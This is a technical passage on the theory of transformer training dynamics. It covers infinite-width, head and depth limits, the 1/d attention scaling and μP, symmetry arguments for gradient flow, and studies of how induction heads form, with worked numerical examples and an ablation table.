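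In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024), Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan study transformers with MLPs, skip connections and layer normalisation. They follow how all the weights, including those for queries and keys, change during stochastic gradient descent. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, describes a very large network by the statistics of a typical unit. The kernels in this theory are inner products between the network's internal vectors for two inputs, at two times in training. These kernels determine how a typical unit changes, but they are also averages over such units, so one has to solve for both together. In the limit, the kernels no longer depend on the random starting weights, but they can still change during training.

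Whether they change depends first on the scale of the output. The two-vector model from the first section shows this, although the following calculation is not from the paper. Write its output as f = u·v/(γm), multiply the learning rate by γ²m, and include this factor in the NTK Θ. Suppose that f starts at 0, the target is 1 and Θ starts at 2. For very small steps, Θ² − 4γ²f² stays constant during training, so when the output reaches its target, the kernel is

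Θ = 2√(1 + γ²)

Setting γ = 1/√m recovers the original model, and the kernel grows by only 0.005% at m = 10,000. With γ = 1, it grows by 41% at every width. Bordelon and colleagues likewise divide the output of their transformer by a constant times m instead of √m, and raise the learning rate in proportion to m. The change in the internal vectors then does not vanish as the network grows.

The attention scores need a similar choice of scaling. The usual division by √d suits the start of training, when queries and keys are independent, but they become correlated during training. If each entry of a key has size one, and each entry of a query moves by 0.1 times the matching key entry, q·k changes by 0.1d. After division by √d, the change is 0.8 at d = 64 and 3.2 at d = 1,024. After division by d, it is 0.1 in both cases.

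One could instead keep √d and shrink the updates to queries and keys. Bordelon and colleagues show that this does not produce a stable limit as d goes to infinity. Under SGD, the gradients that flow back through the network diverge after two or more steps, and only dividing by d avoids this.

### Many dimensions, many heads or many layers

If d goes to infinity while the number of heads stays fixed, each attention score becomes an average over infinitely many coordinates, and this average is the same in every head. The scores start at zero, as in the fixed-kernel limit with this scaling, but training can change them. They change in the same way in every head, so a layer with many heads computes the same function as a layer with one.

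The heads stay different if d is fixed and the number of heads goes to infinity. Each head evolves randomly during training, but the network's output depends only on averages over all heads, which are deterministic. Hron and colleagues had found the same behavior at the random starting weights, and Bordelon and colleagues show that it persists throughout training, although the internal vectors are generally no longer Gaussian. The attention scores can be divided by either √d or d in this limit, because d does not grow.

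For infinite depth, the outcome depends on the factor that multiplies each layer's contribution before a skip connection adds it to the running total. Bordelon and colleagues consider factors proportional to L^(−a), where L is the number of layers and a is between ½ and 1. At the start of training, the contributions are random and partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √L·L^(−a). This is 1 when a = ½, but when a = 1 it is 1/√L, or 1/8 with 64 layers, so the starting kernel loses most of its structure.

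The effects of training add up across layers instead of cancelling, so each layer needs to contribute a change of only about 1/L. With a factor of 1/√L, the output of each attention block needs to change by only about 1/√L, which approaches zero as the network gets deeper. The weights inside the blocks are then effectively frozen, though the vectors that pass between layers still change. With a factor of 1/L, training still changes the weights inside the blocks.

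At finite d, heads remain different in both deep limits, but with the factor 1/√L they differ only through their frozen random weights and the changing inputs to the layer. If d also goes to infinity with the same factor, all scores stay at zero throughout training, so every head takes a plain average over positions.

### Numerical checks and the 1/d rule

Bordelon and colleagues checked whether finite networks approach these limits by training image transformers on CIFAR-5M, a larger data set similar to CIFAR-10. After 2,500 steps, the variance of the attention scores across heads fell as 1/d² when the scores were divided by d, but did not fall when they were divided by √d. In another experiment, adding heads lowered the test loss and reduced the differences between runs from different random starts. Early in training, the squared distance to an estimate of the infinite-head network fell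 as 1/H, but convergence was slower later. Deeper networks with the factor 1/L learned more slowly at first, as expected from their weak starting kernel, but ended with similar internal kernels.

They also trained small language models on C4, a collection of web text, for 10,000 steps with Adam. Adding heads helped whether the scores were divided by d or by √d. Increasing d helped about as much as adding heads under division by d, and considerably more under division by √d. Adding layers brought little or no benefit. These results fit the prediction that division by d makes heads redundant as d grows. But the two scalings also produce scores of different sizes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having varied heads.

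The 1/d rule comes from μP, a method that Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others introduced for tuning large models with less compute. It scales the initial weights and learning rates so that the internal vectors change by similar amounts at every width. Researchers can then find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. The existence of a well-defined limit in which the model still learns features helps explain why this works, because the best learning rate should converge as the training dynamics do.

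In the image experiments, however, the best settings transferred across values of d about equally well whether the scores were divided by √d or by d, provided the updates were scaled to match. The theoretical argument for 1/d may therefore matter only at larger d or over longer training. It also matters less when models grow by adding heads of a fixed size. If d stays at 128, for example, dividing by d instead of √d only shrinks the scores by a constant factor of about 11.

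The theory describes a setting closer to a production transformer than the other theories in this section do, but it does not give an exact limit for Adam. It also keeps the number of training steps, the batch size and the sequence length fixed as the network grows, whereas developers train larger models for longer. The limiting equations require too much computation to solve in realistic settings, so the experiments tested convergence and scaling but did not compare a language model's behaviour with a full numerical solution.

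### Why symmetric training stays symmetric

Some features of training follow from symmetry alone, without taking a limit of infinite size. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), by D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, shows this for sequences from random Markov chains, in which the last k tokens determine the probabilities of the next one. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn table of these probabilities, so the model has to infer them from the context. Because the random draw favors no token, renaming all the tokens does not change how likely a sequence is to occur in training.

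Let σ be a renaming of the vocabulary, and let T_σ be the reordering of the weights θ that has the same effect:

f_j(x; T_σθ) = f_σ(j)(σ(x); θ)

where f_j is the score of token j as the answer. On data with this symmetry, θ and T_σθ have the same expected loss ℒ. Reordering the weights preserves inner products, so differentiating ℒ(T_σθ) = ℒ(θ) gives

∇ℒ(T_σθ) = T_σ∇ℒ(θ)

If the weights are symmetric, meaning T_σθ = θ for every σ, then the gradient is symmetric too. A gradient step adds one symmetric set of numbers to another, so the weights stay symmetric however far they move. The proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss. One symmetric initialization sets the token-dependent attention weights and the output weights to zero. The same reasoning extends to Adam with exact expected gradients, because T_σ only reorders the weights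 and Adam applies the same update rule to each one.

If a matrix compares the tokens in a vocabulary of size V and no renaming of the tokens changes it, all its diagonal entries must be equal, and so must all its other entries. For V = 50,000, this restriction leaves two free numbers out of 2.5 billion. One adds the same amount to every attention score, so softmax cancels it. The other raises the score only when the two tokens are the same, like the multiple of the identity that Boix-Adserà and colleagues added to attention by hand.

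For a chain in which the next token depends on the last two, D'Angelo and colleagues construct a transformer that gives each earlier position a weight of

exp(β₁[recent tokens match] + β₂[older tokens match])

where a bracket is one if the statement is true and zero otherwise. The brackets compare the last two tokens of the prompt with the two tokens before the earlier position. The model then averages the tokens at all the earlier positions with these weights. This is a Nadaraya–Watson average, and training sets the two parameters of its kernel.

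Suppose β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1. An earlier context then has a weight of about 20 if both tokens match, 7.4 if only the recent token matches, 2.7 if only the older token matches, and 1 if neither matches. If the only exact match was followed by C, and three matches of just the recent token were followed by E, the model gives C a probability of 0.48 and E a probability of 0.52. With very large β₁ and β₂, it would use only the exact match and predict C with certainty. Finite values therefore let the model use similar contexts when exact matches are rare.

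Symmetry allows a separate equality bonus for every pair of positions in the two contexts, so it does not determine β₁ and β₂ or which earlier positions the model should compare. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore trained transformers with a vocabulary of five tokens to see which comparisons they learn. In one set of tasks, contexts with the same recent token tended to have similar continuations, and the trained models gave more weight to matches of the recent token than of the older one. A version of the construction with only β₁ and β₂ trainable performed as well as the fully trained networks. A standard two-layer transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation showed the same attention pattern.

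### Induction heads in a few numbers

The circuit in these experiments is a form of induction head. A basic induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position also records that the previous token was A. When the current token is A, a head in the second layer attends to that position and copies B as the prediction.

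In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how an induction head forms during the training of a simplified two-layer transformer. The prompt contains pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, whose label the model must return. Items and labels are random vectors of D numbers, and rotating either the items and labels or the position vectors does not change their distribution. The researchers prove that if all 28D² weights start at zero, they stay in a 19-dimensional space throughout training, so for D = 64, 19 numbers are enough to describe all 114,688 weights.

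In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the final item attend to the matching label, and one controls how strongly the retrieved label affects the output. When they trained these three alone, learning followed almost the same course and was slightly faster. For this reduced system, they prove that the three numbers emerge in a fixed order and that the time the induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

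A fixed kernel could not describe this process. The output weights start at zero, so a small change in the attention weights initially has no effect on the output, and the attention weights contribute nothing to the initial NTK. If the kernel stayed fixed, training would change only the output weights, and attention would remain uniform. The induction head can form only because the output weights grow first and the kernel then changes.

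*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, allows the model to memorise facts as well. It divides the common tokens into associated pairs and uses only the renamings that keep these pairs together. A symmetric matrix can then connect a token with itself or with its partner. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, the theory leaves 28 dimensions, of which four grew noticeably in the experiments. Three of these, α, β and γ, form an induction head. The fourth, δ, outputs the memorised partner of the current token.

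The reduced equations predict how these two solutions compete. Let f_r be the fraction of queries about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and let f_v be the fraction of the remaining queries in which the context contradicts the memorised pair. Once δ is large, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

If both fractions are 0.1, this is 0.19, so the induction head gets less than a fifth of the gradient it would get without memorisation. Repeating the relevant pair b times in the context multiplies the gradient by about b, as long as the context contains many more pairs than that. Earlier experiments found that rare tokens, varied associations and repetition encourage in-context learning, and the theory explains these effects with one mechanism.

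Musat and colleagues tested the four directions by removing everything else from a trained network. The table shows accuracy on prompts that require copying from the context and on prompts that require a memorised association.

| Directions kept | Copying | Memorised association |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
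| Any two of α, β, γ | At most 0.05 | At most 0.06 |

The induction head needs all three of its parts. The memorised associations are present in the full network, but the induction head seems to override them when both are active. Training with only the four directions gave learning curves similar to those from training all the weights. In a network with three layers, any two of which could form an induction head, the starting weights determined which pair formed it. A large starting value for a weight sometimes helped a circuit that did not contain that weight, because it held back a competing circuit.

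These results come from small networks built to satisfy most of the theory's assumptions. The token vectors are fixed and orthogonal, and the heads' output matrices are not trained. The proof shows that a network on the symmetric set stays there. It does not show that a randomly initialized network will approach the set, though such networks did move closer to it in the experiments.

The paper argues that the result extends to MLPs, but this requires the activation function to commute with rotations of the position vectors, including a half turn, which changes their sign. GELU, the paper's own example, does not, since GELU(−1) is about −0.16 while −GELU(1) is about −0.84. Production models also learn their token vectors, and the relations in their training text are far more complicated than separate pairs. As these relations become more specific, fewer renamings preserve them and the symmetric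 set grows. If every token has a unique role, the theory places no restriction on the token comparisons.

### The symmetry of a changing kernel

The symmetry argument also applies to the NTK itself. Let Θ_jl(x, y) be the inner product of the gradients of f_j(x) and f_l(y). Differentiating the definition of T_σ gives

Θ_σ(j)σ(l)(σ(x), σ(y); θ) = Θ_jl(x, y; T_σθ)

If θ is symmetric, the right side is Θ_jl(x, y; θ), so renaming both inputs and the two answers leaves the kernel unchanged. Symmetric training keeps θ symmetric, so the kernel has this renaming symmetry at every step, even if its values change completely.

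With random starting weights, the NTK is exactly symmetric only on average. That average stays symmetric throughout training because, if training takes θ to θ′, it takes the renamed weights T_σθ to T_σθ′.

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) show that a network can learn a nearly symmetric rule with weights that look irregular. They trained transformers to classify points from labelled examples in the prompt, a task in which the names of the classes and the order of the coordinates do not matter. The weights of ordinary networks showed little visible structure. When the researchers forced each layer to respect the symmetry by randomly permuting its coordinates during training, the weights formed a simple pattern, but these networks made nearly the same predictions as the ordinary ones.

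The training data must also have this symmetry. Even common words in natural language are not interchangeable, so training can break the renaming symmetry of a language model's kernel.
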